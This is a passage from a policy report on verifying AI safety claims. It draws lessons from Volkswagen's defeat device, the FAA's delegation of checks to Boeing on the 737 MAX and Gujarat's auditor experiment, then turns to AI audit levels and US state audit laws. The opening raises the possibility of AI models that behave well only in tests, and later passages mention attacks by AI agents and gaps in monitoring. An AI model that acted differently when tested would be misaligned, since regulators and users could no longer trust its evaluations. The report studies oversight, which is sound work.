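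The diesel and AI cases also differ in the evidence of intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote emails about the defeat device, their supervisors approved it, and some employees destroyed documents when they expected the company to order their preservation. No comparable evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately built a model to behave well only in tests. If a model does much worse on the disguised tests than on the official ones, the reported results do not predict ordinary use. To find out whether anyone planned the difference, the regulator would need to examine the training records and question the people who worked on the model.

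## Deciding which checks to leave to the company: the Boeing 737 MAX

No regulator can repeat every test in a developer's report, so some checks have to stay with the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long chosen which ones, because the law lets it authorise an aircraft maker's own employees to do part of its work. It left the wrong checks to Boeing on the 737 MAX, an airliner whose new flight-control software contributed to two crashes.

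### How the FAA delegates its work

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The manufacturer first proposes certification plans that explain how it will show that the design meets the safety regulations. Engineers then review the analyses and test results and make a *finding of compliance* for each requirement. The FAA can make these findings itself or delegate them.

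Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates checks to a unit inside the company. The unit's members are employed and paid by the company but act for the FAA when they approve a document. The FAA chooses which checks to *retain* and supervises the unit.

The main reasons for delegating are workload and expertise. A joint report by government and industry urged the FAA in May 2012 to make full use of the programme so that it could manage its workload and keep up with new technology, according to the inspector general who audits the FAA and other agencies of the Department of Transportation (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015). Representative Peter DeFazio, who later led the House investigation of the 737 MAX, was already asking whether the FAA had the resources to supervise the companies.

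The fullest technical account of the MAX's certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned it after the crashes from a team of specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, led by Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. The team noted that most aviation authorities delegate some checks, and that the FAA's process had helped to produce an exemplary safety record. Over five years there had been one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years.

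That record shows that a regulator can delegate heavily for a long time without an obvious loss of safety. It does not prove that delegation makes aircraft safer, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to the record.

By 2019 Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on.

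### How MCAS passed through certification

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it, so Boeing applied in 2012 to amend the existing certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the review of an amendment concentrates on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect, while much of the rest can stay under older rules.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. It acted on readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets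 the air.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, because MCAS differed from the tanker's version in important ways. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS's novelty, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in September 2020. In 2013 Boeing decided not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because it feared "a greater certification and training impact". An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this, and the committee has no evidence that the employee told the agency about it.

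A system's hazard rating, which reflects what would happen if it failed, affects how much scrutiny it receives. Boeing's assessment rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", so the probability of that failure had to be 10^−7 (one in ten million) or less. Boeing calculated it by multiplying the probability that the system would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions, which it put at 10^−3. The system could therefore pass with a failure probability of 10^−4 (one in ten thousand). The review team wrote that this method was not a standard industry approach. A catastrophic rating would have required a probability of about 10^−9 and a design in which no single failure, such as one bad sensor, could cause a catastrophic accident.

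The rating also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond to unwanted stabiliser movement within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this, and House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee's staff called it inexcusable that Boeing withheld the result, but acknowledged that the company had no duty to share it.

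During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. The company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5.

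MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time. That year one of its authorised representatives questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activations and what a faulty sensor would do. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

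### Which documents changed and who knew

Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which applied only to high speed. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had reasoned that extending MCAS to low speed needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

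A separate analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It considered only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it introduced MCAS, even though MCAS made a false reading from a single sensor far more dangerous. The sensors had not changed, so a review focused on changes did not cover them.

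The FAA initially retained the system safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. The description of MCAS was spread across several of the documents the FAA did receive, and the certification plans left out its low-speed role. The hazard analysis arrived too late to influence the design, and only as a summary. Important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

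Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the people who most needed to know did not. The inspector general's timeline of the certification, published in June 2020, showed that employees involved in flight tests knew, while certification engineers and those who approved the level of pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reported. Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents describing the software's greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

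Pilots had even less information about MCAS, because Boeing removed it from the draft operating manual for flight crews, which did not need FAA approval. The FAA board that evaluated training was not fully aware of what the software did, so it could not properly judge whether pilots needed training on it. Boeing wanted to avoid any requirement for simulator training, which would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines.

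### The two accidents

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The two crashes killed 346 people, and an Indonesian diver died during the recovery work after the first.

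In both cases a faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The crews had to work out what was happening amid several other warnings. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had dived the same way on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020.

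### Where the investigations differ

In a second report, in February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It faulted weak guidance on fitting new technology into existing models, poor communication, and an ODA structure that did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

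House investigators placed more blame on the people involved. They accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it regulates. They described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request. The committee's senior Republicans were milder in their response to the 2020 timeline. AJOT quoted them as saying that the FAA had followed its process and that its decisions rested on assumptions that it and Boeing must now re-examine.

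The investigators had different evidence. House staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including internal emails, and help from whistleblowers. The technical review team spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification documents, so its members could see that nobody had updated an assessment but were less able to see why. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can follow every required step and still withhold a test result that no rule obliges it to share. That should worry a regulator more than a simple breach, because a compliance check would not have revealed it.

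They also differ on delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, and believed FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The House committee's staff thought that letting Boeing's employees represent the FAA created an inherent conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The review team also found signs of pressure. Staff who had a problem had to try to solve it within the unit before turning to the FAA's experts.

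The team may have overestimated what more FAA involvement would have achieved. FAA flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change, but their knowledge did not prevent the accidents. Keeping a decision with the regulator helps only if its specialists share what they know and their managers listen.

### What changed after the accidents

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose technological changes to their aircraft and adds safety reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, according to a Senate description in World of Aviation. The FAA also cannot delegate findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Under that rule, an FAA engineer would have had to ask Boeing for the evidence behind its four-second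 assumption.

The pressure on Boeing's delegated staff continued after the act. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that in August 2021 Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA's Boeing office, wrote that the company's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". The FAA had surveyed 32 of about 1,400 delegated employees, and 35 per cent raised concerns about independence, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*. That is only about 11 people, but the share is close to that in Boeing's own survey five years earlier.

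The act also required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and carried out seven surveys, according to The Air Current. The panel called the introduction of Boeing's safety culture programme "inadequate and confusing", and found that delegated employees feared retaliation for speaking up (AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*). Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members from interference, but managers could still influence their pay and the order in which they would be laid off (Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture*, 2024). The panel also found that pilots had too little input into aircraft design.

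The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), a page of official statements on the panel's work.

The FAA's own supervision remained weak. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's Boeing office was chronically understaffed and that managers overruled engineers who found designs non-compliant. These allegations resemble what House investigators had found. A report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024), judged those processes ineffective.

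The FAA has taken back some of Boeing's powers, but it never ended the delegation. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it began to return the power, letting Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issue certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. This is a sensible place to start, because the work is repetitive and the FAA can compare its results with Boeing's. But MCAS went wrong at the design stage, so getting this power back does not show that Boeing can be trusted with new designs.

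In June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, two of the 14 recommendations that the DOT Office of Inspector General made in 2021 were still open. One was for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology.

### A rule for what the regulator should keep

Other aviation authorities publish guidelines on which items a manufacturer must bring to them, typically based on how critical the item is, whether it is new, and past experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how the FAA chose which items to review itself. A regulator can follow a simple version of the published guidelines by checking new, changed or safety-critical features itself and delegating familiar ones.

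MCAS was all three, but its review still went to Boeing's unit. The rule failed mainly because the FAA relied on Boeing's own classification of the software. Boeing's engineers considered the software familiar, the company's assessment treated the extension of MCAS to low speeds as unimportant, and the FAA learned too little to disagree. The review team recommended that manufacturers report every functional change as early as possible, regardless of the hazard rating they give it. The regulator can then decide for itself which changes matter.

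A decision to delegate should also expire when the feature changes. The FAA could reasonably have let Boeing check MCAS while it was a limited high-speed function, then taken over the check when the software became able to move the stabiliser four times as far. An unchanged part may also need a new check if something else now depends on it, as MCAS did on the angle-of-attack sensors.

Finally, the regulator should ask for the assumptions behind a rating and any results that contradict them. The FAA did not receive the result of the ten-second simulator test, which was more informative than most of the documents it received.

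### Applying the rule to AI

The rule depends on the regulator having the power to approve or refuse a product. Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's certificate, so the agency could choose to make any finding itself and withhold the certificate until it was satisfied. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so no public authority holds the safety decision or can delegate it. An AI company's testers therefore do not act for the state when they judge a model safe, and a regulator that loses confidence in them has no delegation to withdraw.

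In this respect, AI regulators start from a weaker position than the FAA did. The European Commission can test a model and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn, but it normally acts after release. AI regulators can therefore best use the rule to decide which claims to examine first with the staff and powers they have.

Novelty is a poor guide to which checks on AI models a regulator should keep. Engineers specify what a flight-control function should do, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Almost every frontier model is new in that sense, so a regulator who kept every check on something new would keep nearly all of them. The regulator has to rely more on how severe the harm could be and on whether the developer's decision to release would change if the claim were wrong.

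| Claim or change | Who should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, licence, intended uses | The developer | Familiar, and errors are easy to spot and correct |
| Established test on a slightly altered model | The developer, with random reruns by outsiders | Familiar, though careless mistakes are possible |
| First claim that a model stays just below a danger threshold | The regulator or an independent evaluator | Safety-critical, and a small error reverses the conclusion |
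| New safeguard on which the safety claim depends | The regulator or an independent evaluator | New and safety-critical |
| More computing power, new tools or longer unattended work after testing | Back to whoever checked the original claim | Changed, so the earlier result may no longer apply |
| Assumption that staff will notice and stop a misbehaving model | The regulator, with all the developer's evidence | Depends on human reactions, as the MCAS rating did |

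AI models change during review much more often than aircraft. A single revision of the software requirements made Boeing's assessment obsolete, and an AI developer may produce many versions between the first safety test and release. A regulator cannot recheck them all, but it can agree with the developer beforehand on which changes will trigger a new check, such as access to a new tool or the removal of a filter, and require a dated list of all other changes. Occasionally testing an unlisted version would show whether the developer is following the agreement honestly.

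In its own version of the Changed Product Rule, the EU's Code of Practice exempts a model from external evaluation if the company judges it "similarly safe or safer". Boeing made a similar comparison when it treated MCAS as familiar because of the tanker. The Code improves on a review limited to changed parts by requiring the company to consider new ways the model could cause harm. Even so, the AI Office could ask for the company's reasoning before release when a model has gained new tools or the ability to work unattended.

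Outside specialists may understand a new model less well than the people who built it. The FAA delegated checks to Boeing partly for this reason, and some FAA engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. A regulator can ask which assumption matters most, and whether any test has contradicted it, without knowing as much as the developer, but it needs enough skilled people to recognise a poor answer.

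### Whether regulators have the staff

The AI Office's frontier unit has 36 staff, or between two and seven for each company if 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, as the chairs who drafted the Code assumed. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that this was enough. These ratios make the AI Office look better staffed than it is, since the FAA's staff were supervising 1,500 others who owed the agency a duty.

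Suppose that ten companies each send the Office two full Model Reports a year. If four people need a month to read one report properly, the twenty reports take 80 person-months, or about seven full-time staff. Testing every model for all four risks named in the Code would take another 20 staff, if each risk took three people a month per model. That would leave nine people for incident reports, complaints, updates, requests for information and legal work. Testing only the riskiest quarter of the models would take five staff instead of 20. The estimate of more than 150 staff for supervising the most powerful models looks reasonable if the Office is to do much testing of its own.

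California has less capacity for this work. If eight large developers reported every quarter, Cal OES would receive 32 summaries of internal risk a year, which one specialist could read. But the office has no duty to review them, and SB 53 does not provide for staff who could test a model. The office is in a similar position to the FAA staff who received summaries while the important assumptions stayed at Boeing.

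The strongest public testing teams work outside the regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times the size of the AI Office's frontier unit. The US government's CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both have found weaknesses in OpenAI's products that the company had missed. But they depend mostly on the developer's agreement to test models without public weights, and no law entitles them to the reports that companies send to Brussels or Sacramento.

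Europe and California therefore have the reports, while Britain and the US federal government have much of the testing skill. The AI Act lets the AI Office reduce this gap by appointing outside experts to run evaluations. California's officials would find it harder to do so, because SB 53 has no provision for passing the summaries of internal risk to a federal agency.

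## Choosing, paying and supervising outside auditors

Private auditors could do some of the checking that regulators in Brussels and Sacramento lack the staff for. But a developer usually chooses its outside testers, often pays them, and decides whether to work with them again. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Auditors can also depend on a company for the resources to investigate it. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan (2026), in *California is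 deciding who may verify AI*. This does not show that METR softened its findings, and its researchers reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that same summer. But readers of such a report cannot tell how much pressure the auditors were under.

### The Gujarat experiment

In another industry, economists have measured the effects of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an approved outside auditor. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under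 the old one.

The new arrangement changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found. Engineers who did not work for the auditors then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

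Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties or closure if auditors reported accurately, made most of the cuts.

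The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new group got all of them. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a smaller effect.

### How far Gujarat's results apply to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can distort their reports, but the remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a trusted second measurement, which AI regulators mostly lack. An engineer can quickly repeat a smokestack reading, but two honest teams testing the same AI model may get different results.

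Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas the EU's duties for the riskiest models may apply to only 5 to 15 companies. An auditor with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left, so the pressure on AI auditors could be greater than in Gujarat. Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because each new team must spend weeks learning a company's systems before it can find subtle problems.

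Regulators could still have someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. They could also adapt the repeat measurements by having a second team score a random sample of the first team's test transcripts, which would cost less than rerunning the tests. If the two teams' scores differed much more often for one auditor than for others, the regulator would know to investigate that auditor.

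The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outsiders they select. Such a clearinghouse would come closest to Gujarat's central pool. Brundage and colleagues also see an urgent need for researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

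### What an AI audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Testing only a public chatbot from outside is useful, but it is not an audit under this definition.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. That scope is much broader than SB 53's, which covers catastrophic risks. The auditor would look at the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions.

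The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At each higher level, the auditor needs deeper access to the company's models, records and staff.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Claims it could support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best existing practice; recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
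| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Wider access; auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Company-wide claims, with more confidence than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to test the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

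Many contributors to this proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may benefit if audits become compulsory. They admit that the two highest levels are not yet achievable, which makes the proposal more credible.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor sends 2,000 such requests to the public product, using the developer's description of how the filter works to find weak points. Six get through, or 0.3 per cent. Even allowing for chance, the true rate for requests like these is probably below 0.7 per cent. The auditor can report that this version of the public product met the claim in these tests, but it has relied on the developer's word that every other product uses the same filter.

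At AAL-2, the auditor also asks for a list of every place the model runs, compares it with records of computing use, and interviews the engineers who maintain the filter. It finds an unfiltered preview for business partners that carries 5 per cent of all traffic. When the auditor sends the same requests there, the model itself refuses 40 per cent and answers the other 60. If dangerous requests were spread across the products in proportion to traffic, about 3.3 per cent would get through (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 60). The developer's claim is false, although every test at AAL-1 was sound. The practical danger is greater than this estimate, because someone who wanted a weapon and had access to the preview would send every request there.

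An AAL-2 audit could still miss the preview if managers had removed it from the records and told staff not to mention it. To rule that out, an auditor would need the methods that Brundage and colleagues hope to develop for the highest assurance levels.

They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of them is no longer met. In this example, the finding should lapse when the developer changes the filter or offers the model through a new product. An official who receives an audit report can ask for its level, its conditions and the date those conditions were last checked.

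### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, both signed by Governor Newsom on 9 September. SB 813 creates a state-approved class of auditor, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO). Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, designates an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds for doing so, including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

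In its criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical experts and is independent of the operations and management of the company it assesses. But the company can still choose and pay the auditor. The law allows payment at "reasonable market rates" and forbids any fee that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The agency could address that in its criteria, for example by requiring multi-year contracts that a company cannot end early without telling the state why.

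No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says it starts on 1 January. Developers have a legal reason to use it, because a company sued over harm from its AI may cite an audit done to a standard under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This benefit gives companies some reason to prefer auditors who find little.

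SB 813 also does not require an IVO to tell the state what it found at any company. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group, the auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of these auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants are exempt from some requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

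Registration is weaker evidence of an auditor's quality than designation as an IVO, since the register's main purpose is to make auditors identifiable and subject to rules of conduct. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between auditors and companies, because an auditor who hopes to join a company has a reason to judge it leniently.

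Like SB 813, AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit. The auditor's signed report goes to the company that hired it.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million (MS Law Group, *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, 2026).

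Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the rules on safety frameworks and audits follow in a second stage (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The yearly audits start in 2028, which gives the companies and their future auditors about a year and a half from the signing to prepare.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the act, which is largely modelled on SB 53, so a developer with a weak safety framework could pass. The act also leaves the developer to hire the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Illinois officials who want some protection against this could give more weight to auditors with a California designation, once any exist.

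The companies that signed the White House accord in September have made a similar promise, though no law requires it. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A company that hires its auditor a month before its own standards are due may have a say in what the auditor checks against. OpenAI chose its own embedded assessors and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, has already presented them as part of its commitments under the accord.

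| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who approves auditors | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, before the experiment | The factory | The factory | The state regulator | The factory, by hiring another |
| Gujarat, during the experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | The state regulator | The factory cannot |
| SB 813 (California) | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, with no link to the result | Government Operations Agency | The developer can hire another; the agency can end the designation |
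| AB 1405 (California) | The company that wants the audit | Normally that company | The agency, through registration | The company can hire another; the agency can strike the auditor off |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | The act requires independence from the developer | Presumably the developer, by hiring another the next year |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No common government scheme | The developer |

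The EU's Code of Practice bars external evaluators from depending financially on the company but has the company appoint them. In all the AI arrangements in the table, the developer can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. California can also remove a dishonest auditor, but it has no power to stop a developer from replacing an honest one.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

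Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September, after a series of attacks by AI agents, and told state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

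On 18 November, Newsom presented recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that the companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

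Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical skill. They would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continually and send unredacted findings to regulators. This would close the largest gap in SB 813, because officials would no longer have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak to learn what an auditor had found.

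Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for California's plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove they comply, and that a court could stop further development until they did. He is right that the burden of proof matters, because otherwise a company could defeat an audit by supplying too little evidence to support any conclusion.

The recommendations are less definite on who chooses the auditor. Under them, the state would consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which would bring California closer to the Gujarat model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI praised the section on auditors but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays them (the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026)). If lawmakers adopt licensing but let companies select and pay their auditors, licensed auditors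 will have much the same reason to please their clients as unlicensed ones.

Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. If the surcharge were proportional to the fee, a company would pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a superficial one. A charge based on the company's revenue would avoid that.

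### The draft bill and its status

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The bill would require outside oversight of large developers and create the shutdown power. If lawmakers didn't pass it in time, Newsom expected his successor to finish the job five or six months later (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

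By early December the 30-day plan looked unlikely to succeed. All bills from the previous legislative session had lapsed on 30 November. Lawmakers were due to meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise the new session, then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, thought a special session was unlikely and expected the new governor and lawmakers to take up the issue in January (KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026)).

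Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective on signature with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. The recommendations will not be binding until a law takes effect.

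### Objections to mandatory audits

Few people are qualified to do the work. Wiblin, who wants audits as soon as possible, concedes that there are not yet enough evaluators to examine every company in depth. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months, and covers one subject. If ten developers each needed four assignments of that size a year, the work would take 960 person-months, or 80 people working full time. That is few people for an industry, but many for the handful of groups that now do the work. The shortage is a good reason to phase audits in, starting with the largest developers, but not to wait until there are more auditors, because few people will train for a job that no one is required to pay for.

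The shortage of auditors weakens the case for random assignment. If only two groups can assess a risk and one of them also does business with the developer, the state has only one independent group to assign. Officials could still approve the contract and decide when the auditor changes, so that the company could not dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

Businesses also object that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce called an early version of AB 1405 premature for this reason, according to *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony*, Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of a hearing. The objection is strong against a verdict such as "this model is safe", because two auditors could apply different tests and reach opposite answers. It is weaker against an audit of facts, such as whether a company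 ran the number of tests it reported or whether its filter covers every product, because checking these requires no agreed standard of danger. Such audits could begin while the state writes its standards.

Developers may have too much influence over the eventual standards. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, and their companies have some reason to expose each other's weak practices, but all the companies would benefit from an easy standard.

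Security is a more serious worry. An auditor with access to model weights, or to a list of prompts that defeat a filter, becomes a target for thieves, as does an agency that receives unredacted findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers. AI tools could also summarise information that is too sensitive to share. None of these precautions removes the risk, so the state should ask for unredacted findings but seldom for the underlying material.

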